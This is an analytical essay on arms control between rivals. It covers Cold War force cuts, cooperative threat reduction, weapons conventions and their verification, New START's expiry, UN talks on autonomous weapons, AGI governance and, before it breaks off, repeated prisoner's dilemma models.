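On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev (1988), in *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*, promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total, within two years, whatever happened in negotiations. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband by 1991. Altogether, 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks would leave those countries, and the divisions that stayed would take on an "unambiguously defensive" structure. Including the western Soviet Union, the cuts would total 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery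 systems and 800 combat aircraft (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

Gorbachev also withdrew assault landing troops and units trained to cross rivers under fire. An army needs these much less to defend East Germany than to advance to the Rhine. His choice of units therefore fits the third premise better than the headline number does.

The cuts still left the Warsaw Pact with more tanks and artillery than NATO. A British minister told Parliament a week later that this advantage would fall from about 3:1 to 2.5:1, according to Hansard (1988). Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* accepted that the changes could greatly reduce Moscow's ability to attack by surprise, but questioned whether the Soviets would destroy the tanks or just move them further back. By late 1990 the Soviet army had moved thousands of tanks beyond the Urals, outside the area covered by the talks on European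 forces. This annoyed Western negotiators, though tanks beyond the Urals would need weeks to reach Germany and so were of little use in a surprise attack.

The obvious rival explanation for Gorbachev's unilateral arms cuts is the cost of the arms race. *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*, in the Los Angeles Times, argued at the time that he needed relief from this economic pressure. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) support this. On 3 November 1988 he told the Politburo that the Soviet Union spent more than twice as much as the United States on military needs, and that his foreign policy would "go to hell" if the figures came out.

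The need to save money explains why Gorbachev made cuts, but not why he included a few river-crossing units, since disbanding them saved very little. Nikita Khrushchev also wanted to save money when he cut Soviet forces by about two million people in the late 1950s, but he reassured hardly anyone because he was boasting about missiles and threatening West Berlin at the time. Gorbachev also had a direct link to common security through Georgy Arbatov, who had sat on the Palme Commission. In a June 1988 memorandum, Arbatov advised him to consider a unilateral step such as a large cut in tanks. This shows that the idea had reached Gorbachev, though it does not prove that it influenced his decision.

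American officials were slow to respond. Two weeks before the speech, the American intelligence agencies had judged that Moscow might reorganise its units to fight NATO more effectively and call it a unilateral cut. Brent Scowcroft, who became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, later dismissed the speech as largely rhetoric. By the time the new administration had decided how to respond, communist governments in Eastern Europe were falling, and the Soviet army was losing the territory from which it could have attacked. This makes the cuts a poor test of whether changing force postures can end a rivalry by itself. Gorbachev had also promised other nations freedom of choice in the same speech, and that promise probably did more than the cuts to end the Cold War.

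### The nuclear cuts of 1991

Bush moved much faster three years later. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, he announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He acted without waiting for a treaty and challenged the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev answered on 5 October. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance*, he promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles, bring naval weapons ashore and store air-defence missile warheads separately. Bush and Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, added further steps in January 1992.

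NTI estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons as a result. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (2016) reports that the American stockpile fell from 21,392 to 10,979 warheads in four years, partly because of the START treaty but mostly because of these promises. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, finds no other period in which the United States cut so many weapons so quickly.

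The promises were quick to make, but they had no legal force and nobody could verify them. American officials have since accused Russia of breaking some of them. However, a treaty with inspections of small warheads in Soviet depots would have taken years to negotiate, and the Soviet Union dissolved less than three months after the promises were made.

Bush had motives besides reassuring Moscow. He feared that the collapsing Soviet state would lose track of small nuclear weapons scattered across its republics, and his offer gave Soviet leaders a reason to bring them home. Many of the American weapons had also lost their purpose. Nuclear shells fired from West Germany could no longer stop a Soviet advance, and they could land on Germans or Czechs whom Washington now regarded as friends. The National Security Archive (2016) adds that Bush was taking up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier.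 Those proposals had failed while the two governments still distrusted each other, which is evidence against the view that reciprocal restraint can create trust where none exists.

### Paying to secure a rival's weapons

In November 1991 the CIA calculated in *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* that Gorbachev's promises covered almost three-quarters of Soviet tactical warheads. The agency doubted that he could keep these promises and expected him to ask for American help. That December Congress approved money for what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar after its Senate sponsors.

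The programme grew directly out of the doctrine. Senator Sam Nunn had helped to inspire a project on the dangers of the Soviet arsenal, set up by the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation. The project's central concept was cooperative security. William Perry and Ashton Carter, who co-wrote the 1992 essay, then took charge of the policy in government, Perry as defence secretary and Carter as one of his assistant secretaries.

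American money paid for better fences, safer railway wagons for warheads, and the dismantling of bombers and missiles. By Steinbruner's count, the United States and Russia had deactivated about 2,500 delivery systems by 2007 and run joint projects at nearly all the permanent sites of Russia's nuclear forces. He puts American assistance to Russia at some $1.8 billion over those years. That looks low, since Congress typically gave the Pentagon's part of the programme about $400 million a year, though some of that went to other former Soviet republics. Either way, it was a tiny share of American military spending. American assistance also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus send all their nuclear warheads to Russia by the end of 1996.

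Russia's poverty explains much of this. A state that could barely pay its officers had little choice about accepting foreign money, and when Russia grew richer and more hostile it wanted less of it. Moscow let the original agreement lapse in 2013 and ended most of the remaining work on nuclear security at the end of 2014. Critics in Congress had also complained that Russia could spend the money it saved on dismantling old missiles on building new ones. But the two countries did share an interest in securing the warheads, because a stolen one could have gone off in Moscow as easily as in New York, and even Russian officers who disliked Americans had reason to want better locks.

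Steinbruner himself thought the programme fell well short of the idea behind it. Both countries went on planning to deter each other. While American technicians guarded Russian missiles, the United States was also preparing to destroy those missiles, and it kept enough weapons on alert to threaten Russia's ability to retaliate.

### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil came closer to the full idea. In the 1970s both had military governments and nuclear ambitions, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina announced in November 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil made the same announcement in September 1987. Brazil's armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme, and its air force dug a deep shaft in the Amazon that could have been used for a nuclear test.

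Each government told the other about its enrichment work before announcing it publicly. In July 1987 President José Sarney of Brazil visited Argentina's enrichment plant, and the following April President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited Brazil's. Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, closed the Amazon shaft in September 1990. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to verify that they did. ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. That December both countries also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

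Even here, inspection had limits. In 2004 Brazil hid parts of its new centrifuges behind panels, saying it wanted to protect industrial secrets. The IAEA eventually settled for checking the equipment around them.

Other explanations also fit the case of Argentina and Brazil. Etel Solingen argued in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint* (1994) that governments give up nuclear ambitions when they want foreign trade and investment, which both countries badly needed after the debt crisis of the 1980s. Hostility had also faded before the inspections began, and the two countries had never feared each other as much as the superpowers did. They had not fought each other since 1852, they settled a bitter dispute over dams on the Paraná river in 1979, and both resented the rich countries that restricted sales of nuclear technology.

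Richard Cohen holds that members of a cooperative security system must share liberal democratic values, while Michael Mihalka thinks it is enough if their leaders expect to do better together than alone. Argentina and Brazil offer some evidence on this disagreement. They signed their first nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, under generals, but visits and inspections came only under elected presidents. Dictators could apparently begin cooperating but found it harder to allow inspections. Mutual inspection has since survived more than three decades of very different governments, which partly answers Jervis's worry that a government cannot bind its successors.

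### An aggressor, and the European collapse

The most obvious objection is that an aggressor will welcome its rival's restraint and attack anyway. Ukraine is now the usual example. It gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads left on its territory, and in return Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

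Defenders can fairly reply that Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine was giving up weapons it could not readily use. Cooperative security also never requires a country to disarm while its neighbour can still invade, because each side keeps a strong territorial defence. But the arrangement depended on Russia's restraint, and nobody was willing to enforce it when Russia abandoned it. The invasion also counts against the second premise. Russia gathered its troops for months in view of satellites, and American officials published their warnings, but Ukraine needed weapons and allies more than notice.

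A wider objection is that most of the European system has gone. Russia stopped applying the treaty on conventional forces in 2007 and formally left in 2023. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, the United States and Russia then left the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, and New START has since expired. In *No Losers*, Perkovich recalls a Cold War jibe that governments can agree on arms control only when they get on too well to need it. He answers that restraint and better relations strengthen each other. The cuts of 1988 partly support him, since they came when the two armies still faced each other across Germany, but the failure to agree on tactical weapons before 1991 supports the critics.

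Perkovich blames both Russia and the United States for the collapse. Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them, as it did with the ABM Treaty and the nuclear deal with Iran. He also suggests that cheating can be a sign that the military balance has shifted against one party since it signed. The treaty on conventional forces balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved within months and several of its members later joined NATO. An arrangement meant to keep both sides secure needs revising after such a change, but domestic politics in both countries made compromise difficult. These problems do not excuse an invasion, but they do suggest that the system was already outdated when Russia broke it.

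### China's common security

China's leaders now use the phrase more than anyone else. In May 2014 Xi Jinping told a summit in Shanghai that Asia needed "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security". He made this the first commitment of his Global Security Initiative, announced in April 2022. The commitments also include respecting sovereignty, settling disputes peacefully and taking every country's legitimate security concerns seriously. Chinese officials also say that security is indivisible, meaning that no state should strengthen its own at the expense of others.

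The language of Xi Jinping's Global Security Initiative could have come from the Palme Commission, but critics in the United States and Europe see it as condemning American alliances as threats while ignoring China's own forces. Xi launched the initiative two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russia had used the same argument about indivisible security to object to NATO's expansion. China has built military bases on reefs in the South China Sea that its neighbours also claim, and by American estimates it has roughly tripled its nuclear warheads since 2020. In July 2024 it suspended arms-control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan, contrary to the Palme Commission's sixth principle, that arms negotiations should not be linked to political events.

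China has also practised cooperative security in the stricter sense. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that each side would keep no more than 130,400 troops within 100 kilometres of their shared borders, with the four former Soviet states counting as one side. The agreement continued a process begun by Gorbachev, whose cuts had included forces facing China. Chinese officials accepted numerical limits and inspections there because they had settled most of the border disputes and did not want to fight over the rest. They have offered nothing similar around Taiwan, which they regard as a domestic matter and where the threat of force is part of their policy. The critics are therefore right about the disputes that worry Washington most, but it would be wrong to conclude that the phrase has never meant anything.

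### What it would require for military AI

In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged the major powers not to seek "absolute military advantage". This applies common security to software, for which the third premise is hard to meet. Inspectors can confirm that a state has pulled its tanks back from a border, but watching it delete a targeting program tells them little, because the state can reinstall the program the same day.

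One group of proposals therefore starts with shared safety research. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by researchers from the United States, China and other countries, compares this to rival aircraft manufacturers sharing information about accidents. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, warns that joint work could speed up a rival's progress or expose secrets. It suggests that verification methods and shared protocols are among the more suitable subjects.

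The Nunn-Lugar programme is an encouraging precedent, since the United States paid for a rival's safety because an accident would have hurt Americans too. But securing Russian depots did not make the warheads inside more accurate, whereas some AI safety research also improves the weapon. For example, research that stops a drone from mistaking a bus for a tank also makes it better at hitting tanks. Sharing work on preventing unauthorised use, or on shutting down an AI agent that has escaped, would give a rival less military advantage.

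Other proposals limit particular uses. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, suggested in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) that the United States, Russia and China agree not to break into each other's nuclear command systems. AI that finds software flaws quickly makes such an agreement more urgent. Perkovich doubts that anyone can verify limits on cyber capabilities, and thinks the most states can do is agree on targets to leave alone and on ways to limit the damage. Under a rule protecting certain targets, a state could detect a violation by finding an intruder in its own command network, without inspecting anyone's code, but it would still have to work out who the intruder was. Horowitz and Scharre's proposal to keep autonomous weapons out of agreed areas is the nearest equivalent to pulling back tanks.

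Peter Quaranto, writing for the Kroc Institute, suggests that countries unwilling to sign a treaty begin with voluntary steps, alone or in pairs. Bush and Gorbachev showed in 1991 how quickly such steps can work, but they were mostly giving up weapons that their armed forces no longer wanted. A commitment to keep human control over nuclear launch would be similar, since few generals want to hand that decision to a machine. Armed forces would be less willing to give up drones that find their own targets, because armies in Ukraine use AI guidance to get past jamming.

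The hardest step would be to stop using AI to hunt the weapons a rival relies on for retaliation. Perkovich wants future talks to focus on capabilities that threaten those weapons and that each side can monitor well enough to limit. He also asks whether the United States would openly base its China policy on mutual vulnerability. For AI, that would mean giving up software that tracks Chinese missile launchers. The Pentagon would want that software in any war over Taiwan, and China could never be sure the Pentagon had deleted it.

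## Treaties that ban or limit weapons

Treaties make restraint a legal duty by banning a weapon or capping the number each side can have. A treaty eases the security dilemma only if its members believe that the others are complying. Three treaties on weapons of mass destruction have dealt with compliance in very different ways.

| Treaty | What it does | How members check compliance |
|---|---|---|
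| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997) | Bans chemical weapons for its 193 members | Declarations, routine inspections and inspections on demand |
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force since 1975) | Bans biological weapons for nearly 190 members | No inspections; members can complain to the UN Security Council |
| New START (2011–2026) | Capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, exchanges of data and up to 18 inspections a year |

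### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that fits that purpose. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War, but factories also use it to make plastics. They may produce thousands of tonnes if their government declares the plant and admits inspectors. Sarin has almost no civilian use, so a state may hold at most one tonne of sarin and similar agents combined, and only for research, medicine or protection.

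The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. The United States was the last to finish.

A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of hiding something can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on its territory. The suspected state cannot refuse, but it can cover equipment, switch off computers and limit inspectors to rooms chosen at random. It can also keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land, which is enough time to remove a few flasks but too little to move a factory. No member demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, probably in part because one that found nothing would have helped a guilty state look innocent.

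Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government, and Russia then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. Russia announced in September 2017 that it had destroyed the last of its own chemical weapons. Six months later a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent invented by Soviet scientists. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence.

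The inspectors have been good at accounting for the stockpiles an army would need in a war. They are much less likely to find the few grams needed for a murder, and they cannot punish a government that has an ally on the Security Council.

### Biological weapons

The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which gave no one the right to inspect for violations. From 1995 to 2001, members negotiated a protocol to close this gap. The final draft would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and some other facilities. International staff would have visited randomly selected declared facilities and investigated suspected violations.

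On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said changes could not solve the problem. He argued that the draft would not catch cheats and that its visits would put biodefence work and drug companies' secrets at risk.

An example with invented numbers shows why visits might catch so few weapons programmes. Suppose that two of 1,000 declared laboratories secretly work on weapons. A visit finds something suspicious at half of the guilty laboratories, but also at 5 per cent of the innocent ones, because the equipment is much the same. Visiting all of them would cast suspicion on one guilty laboratory and about 50 innocent ones. Supporters of the protocol answered that visits would still make cheating harder, since a government would have to move its weapons work to an undeclared site, whose discovery would itself be incriminating.

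Iran and several other countries were also an obstacle, because they wanted Western governments to relax their export controls on biological equipment, which Washington refused to do. But the other members were unwilling to go ahead without the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. The Bush administration announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty that same month, so its opposition probably came from a dislike of binding treaties as well as worries about secrets.

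Complaining to the Security Council has been a poor substitute for inspections. In 2022 Russia used this procedure to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories, but only China voted with it for an investigation. Even with more votes the request would have failed, because the United States, a permanent member, could have vetoed an inquiry into its own conduct.

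In December 2022 members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, including by reconsidering verification. Two years later members came close to creating one body to review scientific developments and another to help poorer members, but could not reach consensus. In early December 2026 the treaty still had no inspectors and no agreed verification system. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027.

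At the UN in September 2025, President Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the treaty with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how it would work. AI could compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, its equipment purchases and satellite photographs much faster than human analysts can, and identify laboratories that deserve a closer look. It could not show what happens inside them, and the example above suggests that it would also flag many innocent ones. Without a right to visit, nobody could clear up the suspicion. Other governments would also want to know who had trained the system and on which data, for the same reason that Chinese officials distrust American chips.

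### Nuclear limits after New START

New START did not require the United States or Russia to give up nuclear weapons. It limited each of them to:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and left out short-range weapons and warheads in storage.

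Satellite images can be used to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads on a missile. Inspectors therefore chose a missile after arriving at a base, and the crew opened its nose with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design. If a tenth of a country's missiles had carried more warheads than it declared, ten such checks in a year would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one false declaration, so large-scale cheating would have been hard to hide for long.

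Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. The United States then stopped sending its own data, and American officials later said they could no longer certify that Russia was complying with the warhead limit. The treaty had therefore lost most of its verification three years before it expired on 5 February 2026.

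Trump had said Putin's offer to keep to the limits for another year was a good idea, but his government never formally accepted it. On the day New START expired, Trump wrote that experts should work on a new and improved treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the following week that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The two countries also agreed to resume high-level military talks. By early December, no treaty had replaced New START.

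Both countries can add warheads faster than they can build missiles. To comply with the treaty, the US Navy closed four missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines, 56 in all. In 2025 Congress set aside $62 million, available from March 2026, to make such tubes usable again. If each tube held a missile with four warheads, the Navy could deploy 224 more warheads. American planners want extra weapons mainly because China's arsenal is growing, but the missiles could also reach Russia. Trump wants China to join any new agreement. China refuses because it has far fewer warheads than either of the other two countries, and accepting a lower limit than theirs would make its inferiority permanent.

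### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A drone that patrols an area and attacks any vehicle its software classifies as a tank is an autonomous weapon, because nobody has approved the particular target. A missile that flies to a bridge chosen by an officer is usually not one. Autonomous weapons need not use AI. Some older ones attack any radar that gives off a certain signal.

Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Its members add protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the definition, which describes a combination of weapons and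 technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The definition excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing.

An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination. According to EJIL: Talk!, dropping these words widened the definition. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not be functionally integrated with it, because the battery can fire without the data. Under the new wording, a sensor might count as part of an autonomous weapon just because it can feed information into an attack. The chair of the expert group, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the meaning had not changed.

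The word "capable" also matters for verification. Read literally, the definition covers a drone with an autonomous mode even if its operator approves every strike. A rule on possession would apply to many drones, while enforcing a rule on use would require proof of which mode the operator had chosen.

Observers disagree about whether armies already use autonomous weapons. Activists say that drones that can choose their own targets have appeared in some conflicts, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Experts cited by the German agency DPA say there is no evidence yet that fully autonomous lethal weapons are in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

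### What the experts agreed

The definition was one of a set of "elements" for a possible agreement, which the experts adopted by consensus. The other elements, as summarised by 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), include the following measures:

- commanders should keep the weapons under responsible human command and control;
- they should limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, how long it lasts and where it takes place;
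- operators should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible;
- states should guard against biased data and models, and against people trusting machines too much;
- people remain responsible for using the weapon, and cannot pass that responsibility to a machine.

Several delegations agreed to this only after cuts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported passages. The final text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also refers only to international humanitarian law, the law on the conduct of war, rather than to international law as a whole.

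Not everyone interprets the remaining words the same way. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate says that the references to human control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. An army that interpreted the text this way could change very little.

In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends much firmer rules. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that directly target people, and to allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks. They could not attack a house that soldiers are using, because recognising the house as a legitimate target requires an understanding of the situation. The ICRC also wants to ban weapons that behave in ways their users cannot predict. The experts did not agree to either ban.

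### Who wants a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria's delegate told a preparatory meeting in September that another mandate limited to discussion would settle nothing. Austria also worries that each country will interpret the law in its own way if there are no common rules.

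The United States prefers voluntary guidelines. It argued in a paper for the conference that governments could apply these at once and revise them as technology changes, without parliamentary ratification. It also said that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters that the American position had hardened over six months and that Russia, India and Turkey supported it.

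Russia says existing law is enough and that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control. Like the United States, it claims that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. A more precise weapon could kill fewer bystanders, but that does not mean banning unpredictable weapons would lead to more civilian deaths.

China's position is less clear. It told the September meeting that it supported the continuous development of rules, and it has spoken in favour of a ban since 2018. But its 2018 position paper described the weapons concerned as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once activated, indiscriminate and able to learn beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban on only such weapons would leave China free to build almost any weapon it was likely to need.

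On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution urging CCW members to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 states voted for it and nine, including China, abstained. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

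The vote overstates support for a binding treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of guidelines. Halfway through the November conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives the campaign's worldwide total as 130. Even the lowest of these numbers is a majority of the CCW's membership, but the CCW does not decide by majority.

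### The outcome in Geneva

The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, a demand no other state supported. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and could not formally review how the convention was working. In the early hours of 21 November, it agreed on a new mandate for the experts.

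| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument whose legal force is undecided | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

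The experts must draw up an instrument that sets out how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should put it into practice. They will also recommend its legal form, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. As 日本時事新聞 points out, the decision avoids the word "negotiate". The experts will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews, said a binding agreement was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, said the delegates were putting the problem off for two more years.

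The mandate goes further than the previous one, under which the experts had to produce only elements of an instrument and took three years to do so. But the experts must also adopt their report by consensus. Russia or the United States can therefore block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028, just as either could have stopped the conference from ordering one in 2026. The result is at least as likely to be a weak text of uncertain status as a treaty.

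### Leaving a forum bound by consensus

The CCW last produced a protocol in 2003. Its members failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1996, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a separate treaty, which they signed the following year. Norway led a similar process that produced a treaty on cluster munitions in 2008. In 2017 supporters of a nuclear weapons ban negotiated a treaty through the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority. Anews reports that Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as an alternative if the November conference failed.

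Russia and Britain want to keep the work on autonomous weapons in the CCW, and Russia says that discussing them elsewhere would be counterproductive. A treaty made elsewhere would probably not include the states that lead in these weapons, just as no state with nuclear weapons has joined the 2017 treaty banning them. The governments drafting it would have fewer weapons to protect, so they might also write a stricter treaty, which would make the leading states even less likely to join later.

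However, staying in the CCW would not bind those states either, because a CCW protocol applies only to governments that choose to join it. The consensus rule lets Russia and the United States stop other countries from adopting a protocol that neither would have to join. According to Le Poidevin, American diplomats formally asked at least six governments to support their position on the September text. They presumably thought the wording would matter even if it did not bind the United States, perhaps because it could restrict allies or change what people regard as acceptable.

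If the 2028 report offers only guidelines, the roughly 100 states that want a treaty will have little reason to wait longer. They could negotiate one elsewhere and still use the experts' definition, which Russia and the United States have accepted.

### Do bans work without verification?

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but did not provide for inspections. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe had large stocks of poison gas but hardly ever used it on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation explains much of this restraint. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in the 1930s, Japan used it against China, and Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and in each case the victim had little ability to retaliate with gas when the attacks began. Some scholars credit a growing taboo for the restraint in Europe, and the ban probably helped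 by leading officers to leave gas out of their plans.

The ban on blinding lasers is a better example of a norm. CCW members adopted it in 1995, before any army had used the weapons widely, and no army is known to have used them on a large scale since. States gave up little by agreeing to the ban, because an army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot him instead.

The 1997 mine ban treaty has a more mixed record. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stored mines and international trade in them nearly stopped, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. The treaty has no routine inspections, though people can see minefields and count the casualties. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland said they might need mines against Russia, and they left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026.

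These departures support the claim that an unverified ban restrains only honest states. 日本時事新聞 likewise argues that if North Korea, Russia, China and the United States stay out of a protocol on autonomous weapons, Japan would have to obey rules that its neighbours could ignore. The Soviet germ programme is a worse case, because the Soviet Union promised to comply and then cheated. But the five European governments gave notice and left rather than cheat, which suggests that the treaty did restrain them until they thought staying in it was too dangerous.

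A norm against a weapon works best when the weapon is of limited use, others can see violations, and the victim can retaliate. Autonomous weapons are useful to armies facing heavy jamming, and outsiders can seldom tell whether a person or the weapon chose a target. A ban on all autonomous weapons would therefore depend heavily on good faith. A ban on those whose behavior users cannot predict has better prospects, because commanders do not want such weapons. However, it would restrain only states that carelessly rush weapons into use, not a state that wanted reliable autonomous weapons to kill people.

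In one respect, retaliation is easier with autonomous weapons than with mines or gas. A state that obeyed a ban on autonomous targeting could keep developing drones with human operators, then install different software if its rival broke the ban. This would limit the disadvantage of complying, but both sides would also know that each remained close to having the weapon.

### Does arms control suit artificial general intelligence?

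In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn rejected the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Like Scharre, they regard AI as a general-purpose technology, not a single weapon. Nuclear inspectors keep track of rare materials, whereas AI spreads through software. Private companies also develop most AI, and governments disagree about how dangerous it is.

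The difficulty is greater for artificial general intelligence (AGI). New START could limit each side to 1,550 deployed warheads because both sides knew what a warhead was, but nobody can say in advance which system will count as AGI. A government that agreed not to build AGI would also give up new medicines and economic growth, as well as weapons. Counting systems would be of little use too, because an owner can copy a finished model in minutes.

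Horowitz and Kahn would instead have regulators deal with AI sector by sector, building on the bodies that already set rules for fields such as aviation. An aviation authority can certify software that flies a plane without having to define intelligence. Vaynman and Volpe use similar reasoning when they suggest restricting what states do with AI, regardless of what they possess. Existing institutions could start on both approaches now.

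They are less convincing against the dangers that led people to propose an agency. Rules for aircraft improve after crashes because most crashes harm a limited number of people and investigators can learn from them. If AGI could give one state lasting dominance, or escape from everyone's control, there might be no chance to correct the rules afterwards. Supporters of an agency can also point out that inspectors could still monitor the largest training runs by counting chips. A government could want both sector rules for the AI it already has and limits on training runs to prevent the more dangerous AI it fears.

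## When cooperation between rivals is stable

An agreement between rivals is stable if neither can do better by breaking it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, no agreement is stable, because a state gains by arming whatever its rival does. But rivals usually deal with each other for decades, so a state that cheats this year may face an armed opponent for many years.

### Playing the game repeatedly

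Suppose two states play the prisoner's dilemma every year. Each gets 3 points if both show restraint and 1 if both arm. If only one arms, it gets 5 and its rival gets 0. Both follow grim trigger, a strategy in which a state shows restraint until it discovers that the other has armed, then arms every year after that.

A point next year is worth only *δ* points today. The discount factor *δ* can represent impatience or, as in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), the probability that the game continues.

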